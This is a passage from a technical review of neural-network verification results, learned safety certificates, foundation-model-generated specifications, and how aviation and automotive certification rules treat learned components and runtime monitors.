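Developers of verifiers compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams took part. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the problems concern small sentence classifiers,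 however, so the total says little about cars and aircraft. Some of its results on more relevant problems were:

| Problem | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition when the camera moves slightly | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
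| Small object detector (YOLO) | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The tools have improved a lot on the aircraft problems. When researchers first posed these problems, the tools took days on some and never finished others. In 2026 three tools settled all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

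The National Academies committee judged that verification is orders of magnitude behind current perception models, and named VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters, as an example of what verifiers could not yet handle well. Verification tools have now succeeded on that example, completing all eighteen proofs attempted. But VGG16 is an old design, and the proofs show only that, for eighteen chosen images, specified small changes to the pixels do not change the network's answer.

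In the indoor problems, such changes can be as slight as moving the camera by ten micrometres. The example car's camera moves 1.5 metres between consecutive images, 150,000 times as far.

Training a network so that proofs succeed also lowers its accuracy. One such network in the competition classified 83.5 percent of photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly. The winning tool could also prove for only 66 percent of the photographs that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness range leaves the answer correct. A network trained for a limit of 8/255 classified 57 percent of photographs correctly, and proofs covered 35 percent.

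The committee's judgement therefore still holds for perception, although parameter counts are weaker evidence for it than they were. The committee also judged that existing methods could not provide meaningful guarantees for foundation models, which are very large networks trained on broad data. Many foundation models are transformers, but the transformer classifiers in the competition have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. The competition's winner proved 123 of the 200 statements about them. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, but the benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so the benchmark is poorly suited to exposing false proofs.

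### When the verifier is wrong

ACT's result raises the question of how to check the verifier itself. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer in the main track, and the winner gave one. That count includes both false proofs and counterexamples that turned out to be invalid when the organisers ran them. False proofs are more serious because they could lead to an unsafe controller being put in a vehicle, whereas invalid counterexamples waste engineers' time.

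Some disagreements between verifiers come from rounding. Their proofs usually apply to exact real arithmetic, but the network runs in limited precision. In a set of 50 cruise-control problems, the winner reported 34 proofs, while two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, the tools contradicted each other on at least one problem. The organisers penalised none of them because, under the rules, a counterexample that misses by no more than 0.0001 counts but does not overturn another tool's proof.

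Vibecheck, the second-place tool, gave no incorrect answers. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, a programming assistant based on a language model, so a learned model wrote most or all of a program that verifies learned models. That need not bring back the problem of each checker needing another checker, because engineers can test a verifier on problems with known answers, and the competition includes a hundred of these.

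A stronger remedy is for the verifier to write out its full proof, so that a much smaller program can check every step. A small checker is a far better candidate than any neural network for what Littlewood and Rushby call possible perfection. The competition's organisers describe making such proofs mandatory as a longer-term goal.

### Learned certificates

Verification is most useful when training does the search and the verifier only has to check the result. Barrier and Lyapunov functions are hard to derive by hand for complicated plants. Engineers can instead train a network to represent such a function, then use a verifier to check its conditions at every state in a region. If training went wrong, the check fails, and the engineers get no certificate rather than a false guarantee. The verifier may also return a counterexample that they can add to the training data.

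A learned barrier function is a kind of learned monitor, since its sign indicates whether the current state is safe. So engineers can sometimes prove a learned monitor correct, relative to a model of the plant, when the state is low-dimensional.

One set of competition problems merges a certificate, a controller and a plant model into a single network, for control tasks with two to six state variables. The verifier must show that every state the certificate marks as safe obeys the safety limits, and that the plant never leaves the marked set. The best tools settled all twelve problems, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. The problems include certificates from before and after fine-tuning, so the even split may just mean that the fine-tuning worked.

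The quadrotor problems in the table above use a learned Lyapunov function and a plant model that is also a small neural network, trained to imitate the quadrotor's equations of motion. The 68 proofs therefore apply to that plant model. Extending them to a real drone still requires a bound on how much the model differs from the drone.

### A fault-tolerant barrier that nobody verified

Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults*, trained barrier functions for robots whose sensors may fail or be attacked. They built on an existing type of barrier function that keeps a separate state estimate and barrier condition for each listed fault, and added a neural network to represent the barrier. Training penalises the network for marking unsafe states as safe and for including boundary states where no command satisfies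 every condition, and rewards it for a larger safe region.

They simulated two cases. In one, a robot with two satellite-positioning receivers had to pass a pedestrian while an attacker falsified one receiver's readings. In the other, a spacecraft with a faulty position reading had to stay between 0.25 and 1.5 units from a target. The fault-tolerant version stayed safe in both. A neural barrier trained without accounting for faults let the robot hit the pedestrian and the spacecraft break its distance limits.

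The evidence that the barriers are valid is weaker than the paper's word "guarantee" implies. Zhang and colleagues infer each barrier's validity from a training penalty that approached zero, but the penalty covers only sampled states. Their theorem requires the spacing between samples to shrink towards zero, whereas they used a spacing of 0.125 for the robot and 1 for the spacecraft, whose six state variables each range from −2 to 2.

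That gives the spacecraft 4,096 samples, of which only about four would fall inside the forbidden sphere around the target. Using the robot's spacing would take 32⁶ samples, or about a billion. A verifier avoids this problem by bounding whole regions, but the paper does not use one. Zhang's 2025 dissertation develops exact verification for neural barrier functions in a chapter on deterministic systems without sensor faults. The dissertation covers the fault-tolerant version separately, with the same two case studies.

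### The specification gap

The strongest results so far all concern networks with a few physically meaningful inputs. An engineer can write a rule about five numbers that describe two aircraft, and a verifier can check it for every combination of those numbers. For the example car's detector, the rule would be something like "whenever the image contains a pedestrian, report one". Nobody can formally define which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian, so the verifier would have nothing to check, however much computing power it had. The current challenges listed in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) include both scale and the limited range of properties that engineers can express.

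As a substitute for general correctness, vision researchers prove that a network's answer on a photograph with a known label stays correct under small changes to the pixels. If the photograph shows a pedestrian, the proof does not cover a different pedestrian, or the same one in another coat. The same calculation could also prove that a wrong answer is stable, for example that a detector will keep classifying a photograph of an overturned trailer as clear road under every small change.

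The National Academies committee notes that realistic changes, such as different weather, often cannot be expressed as simple changes to pixels. It suggests training a second network to generate realistic variations and then verifying the two networks together. The competition includes several problems of this kind. In one, a generator turns four numbers into an image of the view from a taxiing aircraft. Two of the numbers give the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two represent variation in the surroundings. A learned controller then steers the aircraft using that image. The problem is manageable because it has only four inputs, and nine tools settled all 60 statements.

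But the proof covers only images the generator can produce. The generator is also learned, and if its training data contained no overturned trailers, none of its images will show one. Engineers would have to show that it can reproduce every view the aircraft or car might encounter, which is the same kind of claim they could not establish for the detector.

The verifiable lidar detector from the previous section avoids the gap by changing the requirement. Its designers define only an obstacle of a certain height at a certain distance, rather than a car or a pedestrian.

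### Specifications written by a foundation model

In a related agenda from October 2026, Zheng and colleagues want perception to produce an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and relations, so that engineers can write rules about them. They do not try to prove a foundation model correct. Verification would instead focus on the parts where correctness has a clear meaning, such as the rules, the interfaces between components and the translation between representations.

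Foundation models would also help engineers with assurance. In testing, they can turn documents into simulated scenarios. Zheng and colleagues cite the tools TARGET, which translates traffic regulations into a small formal language and builds driving tests from the result, and SAFE, which reconstructs crashes from accident reports. In verification, a model proposes a program, proof or specification, an independent checker accepts or rejects it, and the model tries again after a rejection. During operation, monitors and limits prepared in this way would supervise the learned controller in a Simplex design. Testing would set some of their thresholds, which Zheng and colleagues say are not formal guarantees.

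The plan is sound wherever a checker can independently decide whether the model's output is correct. For example, if a model translates a verified controller into another programming language, a program can compare the two versions, so the translator doesn't have to be reliable. As with learned certificates, a mistake only means that the model has to try again.

Engineers may need to verify the whole system again after replacing a learned component, even if the new one meets the same contract (a written list of what it assumes and what it ensures). Zheng and colleagues suggest that engineers can skip this step, but a camera network's contract would contain error rates, which hold only for data like those used to measure them. A contract for the driving network alone would also not have covered an effect that Terrosi and colleagues found, in which a safer driving network reduced the share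 of crashes that an unchanged monitor prevented.

Independent checking also stops working when the specification is what the model produces. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a generated specification can be internally consistent and still fail to capture the intended requirement. Suppose engineers ask a model to formalise "the car must brake for any obstacle in its lane", and it writes:

always (obstacle reported in lane → braking begins within 0.3 seconds)

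The rule is well formed, a controller can satisfy it, and a verifier may be able to prove that this controller does. But the rule refers to the detector's report, not to the obstacle, so if the detector misses the overturned trailer, the car can drive into it without breaking the rule.

Zheng and colleagues want engineers to check that generated specifications have correct syntax, have consistent types, can be satisfied, trace back to the original requirement, and agree with observed behaviour. The example passes the first three checks, which software can perform. The last check could expose the mistake if someone replays a recorded crash and sees that the crash satisfies the rule. This requires a record in which something other than the car's own detector established that the trailer was there.

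A second foundation model could review the rule, but it might overlook the same ambiguity, for the same reasons that separately written programs fail together. So people who know what the car is supposed to do must check the rule's meaning. This is more manageable than inspecting a network's 138 million weights, because a person can read and dispute a page of rules.

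## What do certification rules and deployed systems rely on?

Engineers can contain a learned component in several ways, but aviation authorities decide which of them may be used to protect passengers. As of December 2026, neither the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a settled way to approve a learned component as the last safeguard against the loss of an aircraft.

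Aviation engineers give each function a design assurance level from A to E, according to what could happen if it failed. Level A is for failures that could destroy the aircraft, level C for failures that significantly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload, and level E for failures that do not affect safety. A higher level requires more evidence about how engineers specified, built and tested the function.

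Much of that evidence does not exist for a neural network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) gives the example of a standard check on whether tests have exercised all of a program's code. A single test exercises every neuron in a network to some degree, so the network passes after one test and the result is meaningless. Engineers also cannot trace a network's weights back to written requirements the way they trace lines of code.

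### A guard that must be assured

One way to avoid the problem is to require this evidence for the parts around the learned component instead of for the component itself. The standards body ASTM describes how to do this in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), which it wrote mainly for unmanned aircraft.

The design is a version of the Simplex architecture. An untrusted "complex function", such as a learned autopilot, normally flies the aircraft, and four parts guard it:

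- An input manager checks incoming data.
- A safety monitor judges whether the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits.
- A switch selects whose commands the aircraft follows.
- A recovery function, which is the verified fallback, keeps the aircraft safe after a switch.

All four must be "assured", meaning there is enough evidence that their developers met an acceptable level of rigour. ASTM does not explicitly forbid a learned monitor. But the more harm the complex function could do, the higher the assurance level its guards need. If a learned autopilot could crash the aircraft, its monitor needs the highest level. A neural network that has not been through accepted aviation design assurance would count as another complex function and need its own guard.

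The standard therefore ends the regress by definition, but engineers still have to find a monitor that meets the definition. They can also install a learned novelty detector if they treat it as part of the complex function. The detector might make interventions rarer, but it would not count toward the safety argument.

Learned perception could re-enter through the input manager, which takes in untrusted data, checks them and passes them on as assured. For example, a compass heading must lie between 0 and 360 degrees. The manager can also look for corrupted messages, compare readings with a model of how the aircraft moves, and combine readings from several poor sensors into a better one. These checks suit a compass, but a "clear road" report from a detector that has missed an overturned trailer would pass them unless another source, such as lidar, contradicted it.

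Designers must also work out where the guard is effective. For each monitor, they find the set of operating conditions in which design evidence shows that it detects misbehaviour, and they do the same for each recovery function. If D_M is everything the monitors handle between them, and D_RF everything the recovery functions handle, the protected region is

D = D_M ∩ D_RF

ASTM calls this region "coverage", a term that can also mean the share of crashes a monitor prevents. Suppose a car's emergency braking is proven on dry and wet roads but not on ice, and its lidar monitor is proven in clear weather and rain but not in fog. The learned driver may operate only where there is neither ice nor fog, even if it drives well in fog.

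Designers must measure every delay between the sensor input and the end of the recovery, but setting an acceptable false-alarm rate is only recommended, even though earlier tests showed it to be important.

### Evidence about the learned part itself

EASA also wants evidence about the learned component. It calls this "learning assurance". According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, applicants must show that their data represent the operational domain and that they can trace how they produced each version of the model. They must also test the model on independent data, quantify how well it generalises to new inputs, and show that moving it to the aircraft's computer has not degraded it.

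Even with all this evidence, EASA will at first accept learned components only below assurance levels A and B, and only if they were trained offline on labelled examples. It cites the lack of operating experience and of accepted assurance methods. Being a small part of a larger system also does not lower a learned component's assurance level.

EASA's rules are still at the proposal stage. The agency published a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released new draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to operations where the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August.

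The FAA works case by case under its 2024 roadmap. It applies existing rules wherever it can, starts with low-criticality functions, and agrees on special evidence with each applicant when existing methods are not enough. In 2026 it also sponsored research on much more critical uses, including a runway-alignment study, described below, which carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*, reports that the FAA's head said in November that the agency was exploring AI to help certify new kinds of aircraft. That would use AI as an office tool, which is separate from approving a learned component on board.

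Both authorities take part in a joint committee that is writing a common standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft excluding models that learn during operation and any function above level C. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with an analysis of reinforcement learning to follow in June 2027.

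Once authorities recognise the standard, a learned monitor could be "assured" up to level C. It could then guard against failures that increase the pilots' workload, but not against those that destroy the aircraft.

Level C is also roughly where testing begins to be practical. FAA guidance allows failure conditions of this severity at a rate on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. By the rule of three, supporting that rate takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred aircraft would log in a year at 3,000 hours each. For a catastrophic failure condition, it would take three billion hours. Assurance levels govern how engineers work and are not failure rates, but the comparison shows how much more a level A applicant would have to establish by means other than testing.

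### Why a novelty detector fits badly

The two authorities disagree about what counts as good evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the joint standard emphasises the development process over the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the model, such as its expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input. It also wants the data to cover all valid inputs, because the data define the model's intended behaviour.

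This works for a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline. It is harder to apply to a novelty detector, which is meant to respond to inputs outside the data. Its designers would have to define a wider domain that includes the unfamiliar objects the detector should catch, and then show that their data represent that domain. Nobody can check this before deployment. EASA's demand for a measure of generalisation runs into the same difficulty, since such measures usually assume that new inputs are statistically similar to the old ones.

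Monitors that predict a physical quantity are easier to evaluate. If a network forecasts the distance to an obstacle, engineers can compare each test forecast with the true distance and measure the errors across a stated range of speeds and distances.

EASA has not ruled out learned monitors in principle. *CoDANN II*, a joint study by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops machine learning for aircraft, includes runtime monitoring and out-of-distribution detection in its analysis of a system for spotting other aircraft. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers are also exploring runtime monitors as one way to satisfy EASA's requirements.

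### Safety cases for cars

Standards for driverless cars set no comparable limit. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. According to the National Academies report, evidence and logical reasoning must support every claim in the argument. A manufacturer may therefore use a learned monitor if it can support the claim that the monitor works.

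ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, covers AI used inside a safety function and conventional safety functions used around AI-controlled equipment. It offers guidance but imposes no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, extends existing road-vehicle safety standards to AI. A learned monitor with a safety role in a car would fall within its scope and need its own safety argument, like any other AI element.

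The flexibility suits cars, which face more varied surroundings than most aircraft systems, but it leaves the difficult judgement to whoever reviews the safety case instead of settling it in the rule. For example, a car may respond to a fault by pulling over, often called a minimal-risk stop. The safety case then has to cover the brakes, the steering, the decision that something is wrong, and the choice of where to stop. If a learned detector judges whether the hard shoulder is empty, the safety case still depends on learned perception during a fallback that is meant to be safer.

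### Three aircraft systems

ASTM's main example of its architecture is the ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, which has no learned components. The untrusted part is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The pilot keeps control until the aircraft is about to hit the ground. An autopilot then flies a recovery manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft's path clears nearby terrain.

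The monitor has to know how much height the recovery will use up. For an aircraft diving at angle γ and constant speed v, in a pull-up where the wings carry n times its weight, the loss of height is

(v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

Take v = 200 m/s, n = 5 and a delay of one second before the pull-up takes effect. These values are illustrative, not the F-16's settings:

| Dive angle | Height lost during the delay | Height lost in the pull-up | Recovery must begin by |
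| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30° | 100 m | 134 m | 234 m |
| 5° | 17 m | 4 m | 21 m |

The guard can wait until very late in a shallow descent before intervening, so it interferes little with a pilot who is flying low on purpose. It can wait this long because hills do not move, so the computer can locate them on a stored map and get the aircraft's position and speed from ordinary instruments. The same method would not detect a vehicle on a runway. As in the tests of the F-16 fences, the untrusted part is a human pilot rather than a learned component.

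The second system contains a neural network but relies on people to catch its mistakes. Collins Aerospace built a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots, using a compact network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. The function is level D, meaning a failure would have only minor effects. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operational domain, its training data and its test results. The FAA then approved a document setting out how this evidence could satisfy existing rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the network had to meet every requirement that a conventional program would face.

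A pilot can ignore a poor altitude recommendation without harm, so this case is a good trial of the certification paperwork but weak evidence that the same approach would work for a network that steers the aircraft. EASA (2026) warned aviation authorities in September that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, because people can trust a system too much or too little.

The third system is designed for level A and exists only as a design study. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a landing aircraft with cameras on its nose and both wings. Each camera feeds a separate neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and the angle of its heading. A flight computer combines the three estimates and steers the aircraft after touchdown.

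Paul and colleagues put the check in the flight computer because a single network cannot reliably detect its own errors. The computer must signal a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. At ten cycles a second, an aircraft rolling at 30 m/s would travel 30 metres before that signal.

The comparison is simple conventional code, but it detects only disagreement. If the three networks were trained on the same data, they may agree on a wrong position, as separately trained obstacle detectors often do. Two networks that agree on a wrong position would not trigger this announcement either. Darkness affects all three cameras at once, and the network in the study, which was trained on images from one simulated runway, had an average squared error four to six times as large at night as in the three daytime conditions.

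Paul and colleagues call the triple arrangement a simple notional example. They list as open questions how to detect a model's failures during operation and how to estimate their probability. An applicant would need to answer both questions to justify the design at level A.

### Where practice and research part ways

The designs in this table all guard against an untrusted part, but trust ends in different places:

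| System | Untrusted part | What checks it | Where trust ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | Pilot | Predicted path against terrain | Ordinary code and a map |
| Collins altitude advice | Neural network | Pilot | Human judgement |
| Runway alignment study | Three neural networks | Comparison of their outputs | Ordinary code, provided the networks' errors differ |
| Nesti and colleagues' rover | Neural network | Distance measured by lidar | Ordinary code |
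| Perception Simplex | Learned driving software | Geometry of lidar points | An algorithm with a proven detection limit |
| Stojcsics and colleagues' underwater vehicle | Learned fault diagnoser | Second neural network | A learned monitor |

Researchers accept learned monitors much more readily than regulators do. The underwater vehicle's monitor, the taxiing aircraft's failure predictor and the vision-language monitors for cars are all learned, and none had to pass an approval process. Their published miss rates are too high to support an application for approval at the higher levels. Today they offer an extra chance to catch a mistake before it reaches a safeguard that does not depend on them.

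EASA's treatment of software tools is closer to the research on learned certificates. According to EASA, an AI tool may need no qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need qualification if people rely on the output without such a check. A network that proposes a barrier function for a verifier to check would meet the condition of independent verification, while one that decides during a flight whether an image is trustworthy would not.

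The gap may narrow somewhat. *NASA Funds AI Avionics Research* (Ryan, 2026) reports that NASA is funding a four-year project on learned avionics at Stanford, led by Somil Bansal, who also worked on the monitor for the taxiing aircraft. NASA expects the work to help establish a framework for bringing such systems into American airspace.

### Updates after approval

The rules differ most on retraining. ASTM presents easy updates as a benefit of its architecture. Because the safety argument depends on the guard, developers can change the learned component after certification with few changes to the approval.

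This is justified only if the designer can show that the protected region does not depend on which controller is in use. A monitor tested with one controller may prevent a smaller share of crashes after that controller is retrained, as happened with the simulated car in Terrosi and colleagues' study.

EASA and the FAA both start from a model that does not change once deployed. The FAA's first approvals will cover only such models. EASA separates training on the ground from the fixed version that runs on the aircraft. A change to the aircraft's computer or the development tools requires an analysis of which evidence engineers must produce again. EASA also wants authorities to ask how an operator will notice if performance declines or the incoming data drift away from the training data.

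Freezing the model means that the evidence gathered for certification still applies to the model that flies. It also excludes some of the most successful methods from the research, such as the retraining that sharply reduced missed violations after Lin and colleagues' simulated car lost part of its lidar. Under the draft joint standard, an aircraft could not retrain its monitor in flight. Its makers would have to collect the data, retrain the monitor on the ground and seek approval for the new version, while the fleet flew with the old one.

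The National Academies committee wants continual retraining for systems that operate in open worlds. Frozen models are compatible with this only if new versions can be approved quickly, or if the guard covers new objects before the learned component has been trained on them.

### Does a simple verified layer block useful systems?

Manufacturers object more to special treatment for AI than to safety layers. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American aerospace companies, argues in *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* that a learned function should face the same safety requirements as a conventional one with the same risk, and that regulators should judge the whole system instead of the model inside it. It also considers existing certification largely suitable for models that stay fixed after training.

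The ban on levels A and B treats AI differently. In Europe, the maker of a conventional flight controller may apply for level A and try to produce the evidence, but the maker of a learned one currently cannot apply, whatever evidence it has. Equal requirements still would not make approval easy, because the 10⁻⁹ target applies to both and the learned controller's maker has no readable design or complete specification to support its case. *Finding Common Ground* reports that an earlier document from the joint committee, which includes manufacturers, concluded that traditional assurance methods are not sufficient on their own. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, likewise recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

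The more cautious National Academies committee found that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. If that is right, a guard whose reliability does not rest on the same statistics is the most defensible basis for approval available now. Such a guard also makes approval possible for systems that would otherwise have no route to it. ASTM expects its practice to help authorities accept functions that have been difficult to certify by traditional methods.

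But this route to approval is available only where a simple guard exists, as it does for terrain avoidance. No such guard exists for finding a casualty in poor visibility or a safe field for an emergency landing, and these are among the tasks for which learned perception would be most useful. Requiring a simple verified layer for these tasks amounts to refusing approval whenever a failure could be catastrophic.

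An emergency landing system shows the harm such a refusal can do. Paul and colleagues mention Helios Airways Flight 522, which crashed in 2005 after its pilots were incapacitated. Suppose pilots are incapacitated on one flight in ten million, and a learned system could land nine in ten of those aircraft. Over 100 million flights, it would save nine of the ten aircraft that would otherwise crash, even though it fails 10 percent of the times it is used. But if it also took control by mistake and crashed a healthy aircraft once in every ten million flights, it would destroy ten aircraft over the same 100 million flights while saving nine.

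Here the part that most needs assurance is the switch that prevents the system from taking control while a pilot is able to fly, and that switch could be simple. A verified layer would make the learned system worth having even if the layer could not check any of its landings. Current practice has no agreed way to give credit for such a design. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) note that the aviation literature offers relatively little guidance on how a system's architecture should affect the safety requirements of its parts. EASA will not lower a learned component's assurance level because of its place in a larger system, so the landing network stays at level A.
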